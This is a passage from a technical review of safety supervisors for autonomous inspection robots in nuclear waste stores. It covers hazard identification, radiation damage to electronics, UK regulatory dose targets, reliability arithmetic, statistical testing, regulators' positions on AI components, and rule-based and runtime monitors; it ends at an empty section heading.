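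The requirements also barely cover retrieval. The table names it as a source of contamination, but the requirements are meant only to keep the robot from getting stranded. They don't include a tow point, a winch or a second robot, or a limit on how long a worker may spend beside the machine. This gap matters more with a supervisor that halts the robot and waits for help, as in the patrol design of Abeywickrama and colleagues, because manual retrieval becomes more likely.

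### What the inspection table leaves out

In their safety case, Anderson and Dennis sort hazards into four groups: nuclear, conventional, physical and cyber security. "Physical" probably refers to physical security threats, such as intruders, because it is listed beside cyber security. The six hazards in the inspection table are mainly nuclear, with some conventional damage to equipment, and none concerns security.

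An attack can cause the same harm as a fault, which is a reason to analyse the two together. Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher (2022), in *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification*, did this for a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear facility. They put radiation damage to the rover at the top of a tree and worked down to the accidental or malicious events that could lead to it. They then linked each event to something a monitor can observe, and generated monitors from the annotated tree. They acknowledge that a monitor usually cannot tell from these events alone whether an attack or a fault is responsible.

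A supervisor should stop the robot in front of a drum no matter who sent the command, so the source of the command is often unimportant. It becomes important when the attack is on the supervisor itself. In the prototype of Benjumea and colleagues, the stop signal is sent as an ordinary ROS message, so another program on the robot could in principle publish a false all-clear.

The table does not mention lost communications. An autonomous robot may be able to continue without a link, but the people outside lose their camera picture and can no longer take over by remote control. The mine-drone team in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* planned for signal loss and also listed fire and explosion as hazards. The only battery hazard in the inspection table is running out of charge, although a lithium battery can catch fire after an impact, and smoke could carry contamination around the room.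 Charging outside the room removes part of that risk.

The table also has no entry for a person in the room, because the mission was planned on the assumption that people stay out. The depot study, by contrast, rated each hazard once for areas with restricted human access and once for areas where pedestrians could move freely, and it separated speeds below 10 miles per hour from speeds of 10 to 25. A nuclear team could similarly rate its hazards for an empty room and for a room with a worker in it, because somebody will have to go in eventually. Suppose the supervisor has stopped the robot in front of a fallen box, and a worker comes to remove it. Once the box is gone, the stop signal clears, the relay passes on the planner's last command, and the robot may drive at the worker. Requiring a person to reset the stop by hand would prevent this, but it would also require a reset link or another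 visit to the room.

### Radiation and the robot's electronics

The most surprising omission for a nuclear robot is radiation damage to its electronics. *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments* (2025) identifies onboard electronics as the part of a robot most at risk from radiation. The inspection table limits the dose rate but not the total dose, so a robot could stay below the limit on every mission and still accumulate enough dose over the years to fail.

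According to *Using Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection on a System-on-Chip under Gamma Radiation* (2022), accumulated radiation dose permanently damages a chip and eventually causes it to fail completely. Radiation can also cause temporary errors, such as a single particle flipping a stored bit, which can corrupt a reading without destroying the chip.

Figures for whole robots are scarce. Son, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Physics-Guided Robotic Radiation Source Localization along Arbitrary Measurement Paths in Unstructured Environments*, cite two results from earlier tests. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot withstood 413 rem of gamma radiation (about 4.1 gray) without a system failure. The power circuitry of a small computer board called the UP Core began to malfunction at 111.1 ± 5.5 gray. These results do not show that the board tolerates more radiation than Spot, because the dose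 at which Spot would fail was not reported.

At 1 milligray per hour, the UP Core would take more than 12 years of continuous exposure to reach 111 gray. At 1 gray per hour, the surface limit for the Swedish and Finnish disposal canisters, it would take less than five days. *Towards Robotically Supported Decommissioning of Nuclear Sites* reports that the rate can be several times higher still in places that hold spent fuel. In an orderly store, the wheels may well wear out before the electronics do, but close to spent fuel the total dose could limit how many missions a robot completes.

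One board's radiation tolerance is a weak basis for predicting another's, and the tolerance of the sensors is also uncertain. According to the 2017 decommissioning paper, researchers had demonstrated the effects of radiation on camera chips but had not yet studied many other common robot sensors comprehensively. A team whose supervisor relies on a lidar would want radiation figures for that model.

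Radiation is a particular problem for supervision because it can damage the supervisor as well as the controller. The prototype of Benjumea and colleagues runs both systems on one computer, and even separate boards would age together. The nearest requirement in the table requires the robot to check its own equipment regularly and return if it finds an anomaly, but the controller is responsible for that check and would be running on the ageing electronics. The approach in the 2022 paper on gamma radiation is to use cheap commercial boards, monitor their condition and replace them before they fail. A site could more simply log the dose from each mission and retire the board well before its total dose reaches the level at which similar boards have failed.

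Planners can also reduce the dose if they know where the radiation comes from. Many methods for locating a source send the robot towards it, which exposes its electronics further. Son and colleagues instead estimate the source's position from readings the robot collects along the route its main task requires. They tested this in simulation and on a four-legged robot in a laboratory, and say that large, practical environments are still a challenge.

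### When is the list finished?

Dogramadzi and colleagues explain that nobody can prove a hazard list is complete, because neither the system's environment nor its working life has a definite boundary. Hazard identification methods can cover every logical type of hazard, such as "a command arrives late", but engineers have to supply the particular events from knowledge and intuition. This is easier in a closed store, but engineers still have to imagine what could happen there.

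UK law does not require employers or manufacturers to prevent every harm. According to Dogramadzi and colleagues, those who have not prevented a harm must be able to show that it was unforeseeable, that further precautions were not reasonably practicable, or that it fell outside their responsibility. The practical standard for listing a hazard is therefore whether a competent team would have foreseen it, and how much protection it needs is calculated separately.

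Teams often miss hazards that have nothing to do with the robot's task. Dogramadzi and colleagues reviewed the published analysis of a robotic walking aid that could drive itself across a room to its user, and found that it listed no hazards involving other things that might be in the way. They call such encounters non-mission interactions and propose surveying the environment to find them. In a waste store, this would mean walking through the building, or sending in a remote-controlled robot, to note every drain, cable, fire door and overhead crane, then considering what the inspection robot might do to each one.

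Hazards caused by human error deserve a separate search. The requirements for the dressing robot came partly from an analysis of mistakes people could make, but the inspection table lists no hazards that begin with a human mistake, such as an operator loading an outdated map.

If two teams analyse the same mission separately, comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. Wildlife biologists estimate the size of a population in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If one team lists 12 hazards, the other lists 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together the teams have found 14, so about one is missing. This assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. In reality both teams tend to miss the obscure ones, so the true number missing is probably higher.

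A supervisor can respond to an unlisted hazard only if the hazard changes something the supervisor measures. The distance rule will stop the robot in front of a fallen ceiling panel even if nobody listed the panel. This is a good reason to write rules about distance, speed and dose rate instead of specific objects such as drums and trolleys. However, a weak floor changes none of these quantities until it gives way.

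The supervisor can still help people improve the list if it records each intervention. Most stops will have an ordinary explanation, such as a planner that steers the robot too close to corners. A stop that nobody can explain from the map and the lidar record may be the first sign of a hazard the analysts missed, and is worth investigating before the next mission.

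## How much protection does each hazard need, and how is that shown?

The protection a hazard needs depends on how much harm it could do and how often. For their hypothetical pond robot, Anderson and Dennis start with the harm. They estimate that a collision would result in a dose of less than 2 mSv, based on experience of such ponds, although a real project would use the licensee's own experience of the site. This dose would be unwelcome but far from disastrous, since the average person in the UK receives about 2.7 mSv a year from all sources, most of them natural, and the legal limit for a radiation worker is 20 mSv a year.

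### From a dose to a target

In its Safety Assessment Principles, ONR sorts accidents into bands by the dose a person on the site could receive, and gives two target frequencies for each band.

| Dose to a person on site | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 mSv | Once in 10 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 20 to 200 mSv | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years |
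| 200 to 2,000 mSv | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| Over 2,000 mSv | Once in 10,000 years | Once in a million years |

The basic safety level is roughly the worst that ONR would expect of a new facility. Once an accident is rarer than the basic safety objective, inspectors need not press for further improvements.

The dose from the pond robot's collision is below the table's lowest band, so no frequency is set for it. Anderson and Dennis say the same protection strategies would also work for accidents of 2 to 20 mSv. That margin is useful because a dose estimate for a pond full of spent fuel could well be wrong by a factor of two.

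A separate test is whether the risk to a person is tolerable. In a 1992 document on the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations, cited by Anderson and Dennis, the Health and Safety Executive put the highest tolerable risk of death for a worker at about 1 in 1,000 a year, and a broadly acceptable risk at about 1 in a million a year. Radiation specialists commonly assume that a dose of one sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of fatal cancer, so 2 mSv adds about 1 in 10,000. If the robot hit something once in 100 years, and the same worker received the full 2 mSv each time, the risk to that worker would be about 1 in a million a year.

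Even then, UK law requires the licensee to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means taking further precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Licensees usually show this by following "relevant good practice", the standards and methods that the industry and ONR already accept. Anderson and Dennis explain that a cost-benefit analysis is used only where no established practice fits. A simple touch-operated cut-off costs little, so it would be hard to justify leaving it out even for a 2 mSv accident. The cost of a second lidar with its own computer and a year of verification might be disproportionate.

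Before this, the project team compares the available options, which may include not using an autonomous robot. The team can argue that a prototype with immediate disadvantages is still worth deploying for its long-term benefits. Since the consequence of an accident is usually fixed, most of the effort goes into making an accident less likely.

The licensee must also avoid relying on a single precaution. ONR's *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025), a guide for its inspectors, sets out five levels of "defence in depth". For the pond robot, the first level would include a low top speed and a hull without sharp edges. Obstacle avoidance and alarms belong to the second, which corrects abnormal behaviour early. A supervisor that stops the robot before impact belongs to the third, which controls faults that have already happened.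 If these fail, the fourth level is the site's measures to limit a severe accident, and the fifth is its emergency response. Anderson and Dennis note that most of a robot designer's work goes into preventing the event, because the barriers that limit its effects are usually outside the robot.

ONR expects the licensee to define each safety function and judge its importance before choosing equipment to perform it. Here the function is "prevent the robot from striking the pond or its contents", and it should be defined without assuming a lidar or a particular program. Robotics teams often reverse this order by starting with a supervisor they have built and then looking for a hazard that suits it.

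Equipment then receives a class, which indicates how much confidence people need in it. European nuclear regulators also require that a failure in one class not cause a failure in a higher one. If the supervisor has a higher class than the planner, a planner crash must not make the supervisor fail, which is hard to guarantee when both run on the same computer.

### The arithmetic of demands

A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act to prevent the accident. For the supervisor, it occurs each time the robot would have hit something if nobody and nothing had intervened. The basic formula is

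accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand.

If the planner would cause one collision a year and the supervisor fails to prevent 1 in 100, the robot has on average one collision every 100 years.

Engineers can also work backwards from the target. Suppose a collision could give a dose of 10 mSv, which is in the lowest band of the table. With one demand a year, the supervisor meets the basic safety level if its failure probability is 0.1, and the objective if it is 0.001. With ten demands a year, these probabilities must be ten times lower for the same result. Improving the planner reduces the accident rate as effectively as improving the supervisor, provided somebody can show that the planner has improved.

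Hardware failures can stay hidden until a demand reveals them. Suppose a switch fails without warning once in 50 years on average, and staff test it once a year. A failed switch then goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance that it is out of action at any given moment is

1/50 × 1/2 = 0.01.

Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.0008. Licence Condition 28 already requires the licensee to arrange regular testing of safety equipment, and a test before each mission may take only a few minutes.

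The formula is misleading when the same problem causes the demand and disables the supervisor. If a shiny drum is invisible to the lidar, the planner steers the robot towards it and the supervisor doesn't stop the robot. Suppose 5% of demands arise this way. The supervisor's probability of failure on demand is then at least 0.05, even if its program is perfect, and one demand a year gives an accident about every 20 years. A supervisor with a different kind of sensor would help more here than a better program.

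### When the supervisor acts several times a mission

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which level 4 is the most demanding. The standard uses different measures for functions that rarely act and functions that act often.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
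|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Low demand means no more than one demand a year. An emergency shutdown system in a well-run plant can meet that condition, but an inspection robot's supervisor may exceed the limit on its first morning. In simulation, the planner that Benjumea and colleagues used came too near to objects so often that one demand a year seems very optimistic.

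Suppose a robot makes 50 two-hour missions a year, and the supervisor must prevent three collisions on each. That is 150 demands in 100 hours of work. A failure probability of 0.01 per demand, which would give one accident in 100 years at one demand a year, here gives 1.5 accidents a year. Reducing this to one accident in 100 years would require the supervisor to fail dangerously no more than once in 10,000 working hours, or about once in 15,000 demands.

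The target of once in 10,000 hours is a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, which doesn't reach SIL 1, so the task can look easier than it is. If the lidar misses a shiny drum on 1 approach in 1,000, the robot has a collision about every seven years, which is 15 times the target rate. Testing the switches every month also helps much less than before, because with a demand every 40 minutes on average, a hidden fault will probably cause a collision long before the next test. The supervisor therefore needs to detect its own faults and stop the robot when it finds one.

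Some stops are not true demands, because the planner would have steered away in time. Counting every stop therefore overstates the demand rate, but it is simpler than excluding the unnecessary ones, which would require evidence about the planner.

### Two ways of showing that software is good enough

Failure rates suit switches and relays, which wear out at a measurable rate. A programming error is present from the first day and causes the same failure whenever certain inputs occur. Every copy of the program contains the error, so adding a second identical computer gives no protection against it.

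In UK practice, the evidence therefore has two "legs". Anderson and Dennis describe the first, production excellence, as showing that the developers controlled the whole process of building and verifying the robot. For the supervisor, this would include reviews, records of every change, and requirements that developers can trace into the code. For the second, independent confidence building, people outside the development team check the finished software on the hardware it will run on. They also check the testing programme. Their methods can include static analysis, which examines code without running it, and statistical testing.

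Tests can reveal faults that remain after a careful development process, such as a program misreading a lidar message. Process records are also needed because a program can pass its tests without anyone recording which version was tested.

The arrangement is well established. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), an older edition of the regulator's guide, lists both legs among its subjects. EDF Energy (2012) used them to justify software in a section of a safety report for the UK EPR reactor. ONR issued the current edition, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), without technical changes and has scheduled the next major review for December 2026.

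### How many tests are enough?

Statistical testing puts a number on the second leg. Testers present the supervisor with a series of demands that resemble those it will meet in use, and count its failures. Suppose its true chance of failing a demand is p. If the demands are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure chance is below p, testers need enough passes that a system with a failure chance of p would have had no more than a 5% chance of achieving them. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

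n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For p = 0.001, the exact calculation gives 2,995 demands without a failure, and the shortcut gives 3,000. If it takes two minutes to drive a robot towards an obstacle and reset it, 3,000 tests take 100 hours, which is feasible. The supervisor for the busy robot above needs a failure chance of about 1 in 15,000, so it would have to pass 45,000 tests, which would take 1,500 hours. Most teams would want to run that many tests in simulation, and would then have to show that the simulated lidar makes the same mistakes as the real one.

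Engineers have used this method at Dungeness B, a British nuclear power station. A data processing and control system there passed 395 statistical tests without a failure, which supported the safety claim with at least 98% confidence. By the formula above, 395 passes at that confidence correspond to a failure chance of about 0.01.

If the supervisor fails once during the tests, the number of demands required for p = 0.001 rises from about 3,000 to more than 4,700. This assumes the failure is acceptable and doesn't need to be fixed. If developers change the program, the earlier passes were achieved by a different program, so the count normally starts again.

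The choice of tests matters more than their number. Three thousand approaches to the same matt grey drum in the same light reveal little about how the robot will perform in other conditions. The tests have to include shiny drums, thin pipes, awkward angles and dirty sensors, in roughly the proportions the robot will encounter. People can estimate those proportions fairly well in a mapped store, which is another advantage of a bounded environment.

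### What regulators ask of AI

Although the formula doesn't depend on how a system works internally, nuclear regulators give reasons to doubt that it works equally well for the planner's image classifier. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), published by the Canadian, UK and US regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), states that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. It adds that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance. Retraining can also make earlier test results obsolete.

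Testing can still show that a system meets a narrow performance target. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which regulators and nuclear companies discussed how they might justify particular uses of machine learning. One use was inspecting X-ray images of welds, where the target was to detect 90% of the defects that require action, with 95% confidence. By the formula above, detecting 29 such defects in a row would be enough. However, this target allows a failure probability of 0.1, which is 100 times the 0.001 in the supervisor example.

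None of the regulators' documents bans AI from safety roles, but the demands rise quickly with the consequences of failure. CNSC, ONR and NRC place AI systems on a chart by their autonomy and the significance of their failure. When both are high, people may not have time to check an output before the system acts on it, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust components have to limit the effects of its failure. The regulators expect the consequences in some applications to be so serious that using AI would be very hard to justify.

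In its April 2024 policy, ONR (2024) asks for more explanation of how a system works when the safety claim on it is more significant. At that time, nobody in the UK's civil nuclear sector was using AI to deliver a critical safety or security function. Research that ONR commissioned and summarised in its 2026 report had still not found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences.

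All of this is easier when a separate conventional system carries the safety claim. ONR then expects only a demonstration that the AI's failure could not lead to a bad safety or security outcome. For an inspection robot, the licensee would have to explain the supervisor thoroughly but could leave much of the planner unexplained. The three regulators similarly say that conventional limits on an AI system's outputs may let people trust the wider design instead of the AI itself. They recommend the simplest technology that can do the job, and they accept that some failures are tolerable. For example, in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, the risk that AI damages the containment may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that operators avoid.

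In the 2026 report's waste-sorting case, a camera with machine learning picks out particular items from mixed waste, and a conventional gamma detector then measures their radioactivity. The camera system currently detects about 80% of what it should. The existing manual process puts no waste in the wrong category, and the companies want to keep that record. As described, the gamma detector can correct a wrong identification but cannot find an item that the camera missed. An independent system, including a robot's supervisor, can support a safety claim only for the failures it can detect.

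Detectability is central to *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR. Adelard separates failures that ordinary monitors can detect from those that look plausible but are wrong, and proposes introducing AI in stages. The first systems would pose minimal safety risk. The next would have a safety-related role, but guards and monitors could keep them within acceptable bounds, especially in fairly closed and predictable surroundings. AI that is hard to monitor but has tolerable consequences would follow, and then some safety-critical AI under tight restrictions.

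Adelard's risk tables give mixed answers for an inspection robot with a supervisor, which seems to fit the stage with guards and monitors. Full autonomy puts the robot in the high-risk group, but its collisions put it in the low-risk group if they have only a minor effect on safety and a distance sensor can detect them in advance. Adelard says the autonomy rating is not an absolute level of risk, so the low dose may justify placing the robot in the low-risk group. Still, it recommends trying out assurance methods on systems with limited control before moving to fully autonomous ones. It also lists how much a monitor or guard can reduce risk as an open research question.

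These documents carry different weight. The regulators in the three countries say their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. ONR says its report is not a formal regulatory position, and neither of the report's use cases was a mobile robot. Adelard's route map is advice that ONR may or may not follow. The route map suggests replacing the two legs with more finely divided claims and evidence.

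### Practice outside the UK

American practice puts less emphasis on a numerical claim for each safety function. In the annex to their paper, the three regulators list IEEE 603, a standard for safety systems in nuclear power stations. They note that it uses the single-failure criterion, under which the system must still do its job after any one component fails, and they don't count it as a "functional safety" standard like IEC 61508. For a robot, this approach would favour a second, independent way to stop, even if the first rarely failed. It would not prevent one software error from causing two identical computers to fail.

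The NRC, the American regulator, has been preparing for AI for several years. Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (2023) reported that the NRC expected licence applications using AI within the next few years. The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association expects engineers to classify equipment mainly by fixed engineering rules, supplemented by probabilities and expert judgement. UK practice is compatible with this, since ONR also wants compliance with standards and good practice alongside any numerical estimate.

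A wider group has agreed on how to license conventional software. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026 revision) lists eleven regulators and technical organisations, including some from the UK, Canada, China and South Korea, but none from the US. It concerns reactors, so a team building a small inspection robot would have to decide how much of it is proportionate. For AI systems, CNSC, ONR and NRC say that if one of them accepts a system, the others may still carry out their own assessments.

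### Are the existing methods enough?

Anderson and Dennis think that autonomy alone need not prevent a robot from entering a nuclear site. In their view, the established ways of analysing hazards, designing protection and supporting safety claims still apply, and autonomy does not always require new precautions. They identify a gap when part of the safety claim depends on the autonomous software itself.

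ONR agrees that established methods can still reduce the risks of AI to ALARP, and the 2026 project found no fundamental reason its use cases would be incompatible with existing regulation. But it also says that good practice in deploying nuclear AI is still emerging and has yet to be validated by extensive use and regulatory scrutiny. Adelard places the industry early in the first of three research phases.

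The two positions are mostly compatible, because a method can be sound even if few people have applied it to a new kind of machine. But the shortage of good practice makes ALARP harder to show, since following good practice is the usual way to show it. Without good practice to follow, a licensee has to compare the robot with other options in detail, and ONR warns that there is often little real-world data for the comparison. A conventional supervisor reduces this problem by moving the main claim onto technology for which good practice already exists.

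The demand rate on the protective device still depends on the AI. Anderson and Dennis want at least a minimal claim that the device will not have to act too often, but nobody can yet base a claim on the machine-learning components. The team can estimate the rate by observation, but the 3/p rule applies here too. If the robot completes 100 missions without a demand, the team can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of missions will produce one. At 50 missions a year, that allows up to 1.5 demands a year. Two years without a demand would therefore not be enough to show that the supervisor operates in low-demand conditions, and a major update to the planner could make that evidence irrelevant.

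It is therefore safer to design the supervisor for frequent demands from the start. ONR also suggests stricter controls while experience is limited, which operators can relax later if evidence shows they are unnecessarily burdensome. For an inspection robot, this could mean driving more slowly and having a person watch every mission in the first year, while the team records each stop and works out its cause.

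## What can act as the supervisor?

A supervisor can range from a switch that cuts motor power to a program that can drive the robot back to the door. A more capable supervisor can handle more hazards, but its designers have more to prove before a licensee can rely on it.

### Whiskers and a relay

Anderson and Dennis propose two ways to stop their pond robot from hitting the pond wall or the spent fuel. The simpler one, Method 1, is a guard, meaning a protective device separate from the robot's control system. Flexible whiskers surround the robot. When one touches something, it presses a small switch that opens the contacts of a safety relay, cutting power to the propellers.

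The guard contains no software and works whatever the planner is commanding. It works even if a motor driver is stuck at full power, because the relay cuts the supply. Engineers usually wire such switches in a loop that must carry current for the robot to move, so a broken wire stops the robot just as a pressed switch does.

Anderson and Dennis call this guard relatively crude, but its simplicity lets engineers state exactly what happens when something presses a whisker. They can also estimate how often the guard will fail by testing it thousands of times on a bench. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 presses without a failure support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000. A machine that pressed a whisker every ten seconds would finish the test in under nine hours.

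These presses test the switch and the relay, but not whether a whisker will touch the obstacle. A thin pipe might pass between two whiskers, and a whisker shorter than the distance the robot coasts would cut the power too late. The guard can only cut the power. It cannot steer away or reverse, and a floating robot without power may drift back into whatever it touched. It also offers no protection against high radiation or a flat battery. Within these limits, Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that a site could use Method 1 now.

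### A reasoner with a second sensor

Method 2 replaces the relay with a program that can take evasive action. The program repeatedly reads the sensors, picks a rule whose conditions are true, and carries out that rule's action. One rule might turn the robot left if there is an obstacle ahead and clear water to the left. Engineers call this rule-based reasoning. People can read the rules, and a model checker can explore the situations and actions they define. This is much harder for controllers based on neural networks. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes them as hard to interpret and unreliable in situations unlike their training.

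The reasoner still depends on other components to detect obstacles. The pond robot navigates with a machine-learning image classifier, which cannot currently support a safety claim. Anderson and Dennis therefore add a second sensor, either ultrasonic or lidar, with conventional software, and base the safety claim on that. The reasoner receives a warning if either the classifier or the second sensor reports an obstacle, which is known as one-out-of-two voting.

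Different voting arrangements trade missed obstacles against false alarms. The table assumes that each sensor misses 1% of obstacles, raises a false alarm on 2% of clear approaches, and makes its mistakes independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 2% |
| Two sensors, either can raise a warning | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.04% |
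| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.12% |

One-out-of-two voting suits a robot that can stop safely, because a false alarm only delays the work. It is less suitable if an unnecessary manoeuvre could do harm. Three sensors work well in both cases, but a small robot may not have the space or power for them.

The pond robot's safety case cannot use the 0.01% figure. Because none of its claims depend on the classifier, it has to treat the classifier as missing every obstacle. The pair's miss rate is then 1%, the same as the second sensor's alone. The classifier may still prevent collisions in practice, but its false alarms will interrupt the robot.

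Timing is another difficulty, because a proof that the reasoner always chooses to turn away does not show that it turns in time. Some model checkers run the program's actual code instead of a simplified model, but Anderson and Dennis know of none that can also check deadlines. They suggest adding a timer that triggers a complete stop, as in Method 1, if the evasive action comes too late.

Their preferred verification tool, MCAPL, is academic software that depends on Java, and they would rather have a language and operating system designed for safety-critical, real-time work. They think Method 2 is feasible in the medium term if somebody develops the tools. Benjumea and colleagues have since put a verified rule-following program on the Scout Mini, although its only action is to stop the robot.

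### Sensors that fail together

Two sensors that each miss 1% of obstacles will both miss 0.01% of them (1% × 1%) only if they fail independently. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as a thick layer of dust, both sensors miss 0.1% of obstacles for that reason. Their other misses are independent, so both miss about another 0.008% (0.9% × 0.9%). The total is about 0.11%, which is 11 times the figure for independent sensors.

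Almost all of that total comes from the shared cause. Halving the independent misses of both sensors would reduce the total only from 0.108% to 0.102%, so keeping the dust off would help far more.

Engineers call these common-cause failures. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, a 2015 paper on modelling safety systems, defines a common-cause factor as the chance that all the working channels fail in a certain way as soon as one of them does. This factor, often written β, was 0.1 in the dust example. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital control systems in nuclear power stations, estimates β with an eight-category scoring table. The result ranges from 0.001, with the best score in every category, to 0.3, with the worst. For the two sensors above, that means missing between 0.011% and about 0.3% of obstacles. The scores depend on judgement,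 so β is often the least certain number in the calculation, and it can also have the largest effect on the result.

*GURU* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for engineering work, cites operating experience that the main common-cause concern for digital control in nuclear plants is software errors shared by every copy. The established defence is to use different designs. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) states that this reduces common-cause failures but never removes them completely.

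A lidar adds some diversity to a camera because it works in the dark, but dust can cover both and one power fault can disable both. A lidar and whiskers, which sense by touch, share far fewer causes of failure.

### Three modes and two dose limits

A supervisor can also change its response as the danger grows. Abeywickrama and colleagues designed a supervisor for their patrol robot, placing it between the navigator, which issues movement commands, and the program that carries them out. The supervisor forwards or blocks each command depending on its current mode.

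In patrol mode, the robot drives normally at full speed. It slows down in caution mode, when the dose rate is above the lower limit, and halts in emergency retrieval mode, when the dose rate is above the higher limit. A low battery ends the mission in any mode.

The team described this logic in RoboChart. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) explains that RoboChart represents a robot's software as state machines, which are diagrams of its possible states and the events that move it between them. A tool can translate these diagrams for the model checkers FDR, which explores them exhaustively, and PRISM, which calculates probabilities.

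FDR explored all 209 states of the supervisor's state machine and the 415 transitions between them, or 624 transitions in the version that includes time. It found that the supervisor has no deadlocks (states in which it could do nothing further) and is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. Abeywickrama and colleagues also wrote checks that the robot's speed matches each radiation level, that the supervisor blocks operator commands outside patrol mode, and that emergency retrieval lasts until the mission ends.

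A separate PRISM model adds chance events. On each move, the robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone. If it doesn't, its next radiation reading has an 8% chance of being at the warning level and a 2% chance of being critical. The battery starts at 100%, a full-speed move uses 20 points of charge and a slow one uses 10, and the robot may not start a move with less than 30% left. These values are illustrative, not measurements from a real store.

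Some consequences are easy to calculate by hand:

- A robot that attempts all four moves has a 3.9% chance of entering a forbidden zone (1 − 0.99⁴). The supervisor doesn't reduce this risk per move, because the model uses the same 1% in patrol and caution modes.
- The chance of a critical reading before the last move is about 6% (1 − 0.98³). At 50 missions a year, somebody would have to retrieve the robot about three times.
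- Four full-speed moves leave the battery at 20%, below the robot's own limit. The mission still counts as a success because the model checks the charge only before each move, and it includes no return journey.

One of the published PRISM properties also does not match its description. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers caution mode, but the formula requires every mission to reach a moment when the radiation is at the warning level and the supervisor is in caution mode. With the model's probabilities, more than half of missions would never meet warning-level radiation, so the formula would be false even for a perfect supervisor. A model checker cannot detect such a mismatch, so a person has to compare each formula with the sentence it is meant to express.

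### Monitors on the robot's messages

Some supervisors check the messages between the robot's programs. ROSMonitoring, a framework for building such supervisors in ROS, places a monitor between two programs. The monitor passes each message to a separate checker and waits for the verdict before forwarding or blocking the message. Engineers write the checker's rules and can leave the robot's existing programs unchanged.

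*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extended the framework to cover actions, the long-running jobs in ROS 2 (the newer version of ROS), such as driving to an inspection point. Blocking messages isn't always enough to stop an action. If the monitor rejects the request before the navigation program accepts it, the robot never sets off. After acceptance, the monitor has to send a cancellation with the job's identification number. If it only blocked the progress reports, the robot would keep driving, but the program that requested the job would stop receiving updates.

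The monitor was tested on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. One rule forbids the robot to open its gripper while driving. Without the monitor, a request to open the gripper two metres into a five-metre drive made the robot drop its box. With the monitor, the gripper stayed closed and the robot kept driving. This protection is useful for a robot that carries containers, because neither the navigation software nor the arm's software had enough information about the other to refuse the request.

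The monitor adds delay. In a benchmark of more than eight million short actions, half of them monitored, the median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor as without it. The ratio is high mainly because the actions were so brief. The monitor added a median of 5 to 17 milliseconds per action, depending on how much data the action produced, and a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels less than a centimetre in that time. The benchmark's checker approved every message without evaluating any rules, so real checks would take longer. If the checker crashed, the monitor would presumably hold back new commands, but a robot that was already driving might not stop.

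A monitor can also warn people before a mission fails. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a model of how a rover in a simulated nuclear waste store should behave. After each event, the monitor computes which futures the model still allows. It detected that the mission could no longer be completed when the rover measured high radiation, two events before the rover formally aborted. Monitoring took 1.84 milliseconds per event. With an artificial 200-state model, it took about 700 milliseconds per event, after more than six minutes of preparation.

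The prediction is correct only if the rover follows the model, so it cannot account for a seized wheel or a faulty sensor. The tool could help an operator or a planner, but because it only reports problems, another system would have to intervene.

Most monitors treat missing information as a negative result. If no message reports a cut in a barrel, the monitor records that there is no cut. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, show how this can cause errors, using a simulated nuclear inspection rover whose monitor cannot always distinguish a cut from a rust stain. Their monitor records "there is a cut" and "there is no cut" as separate facts, and if it has neither, it treats the answer as unknown. They prove that whenever this monitor gives a definite verdict, a monitor with complete information would give the same one.

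A supervisor needs a rule for "unknown" results. Stopping is the cautious choice, but if the camera often can't distinguish rust from cuts, the robot will stop at many old barrels. The rule must also cover missing dose readings, because a supervisor that treats them as zero would let the robot drive on after the meter had failed.

### Backup controllers and barriers

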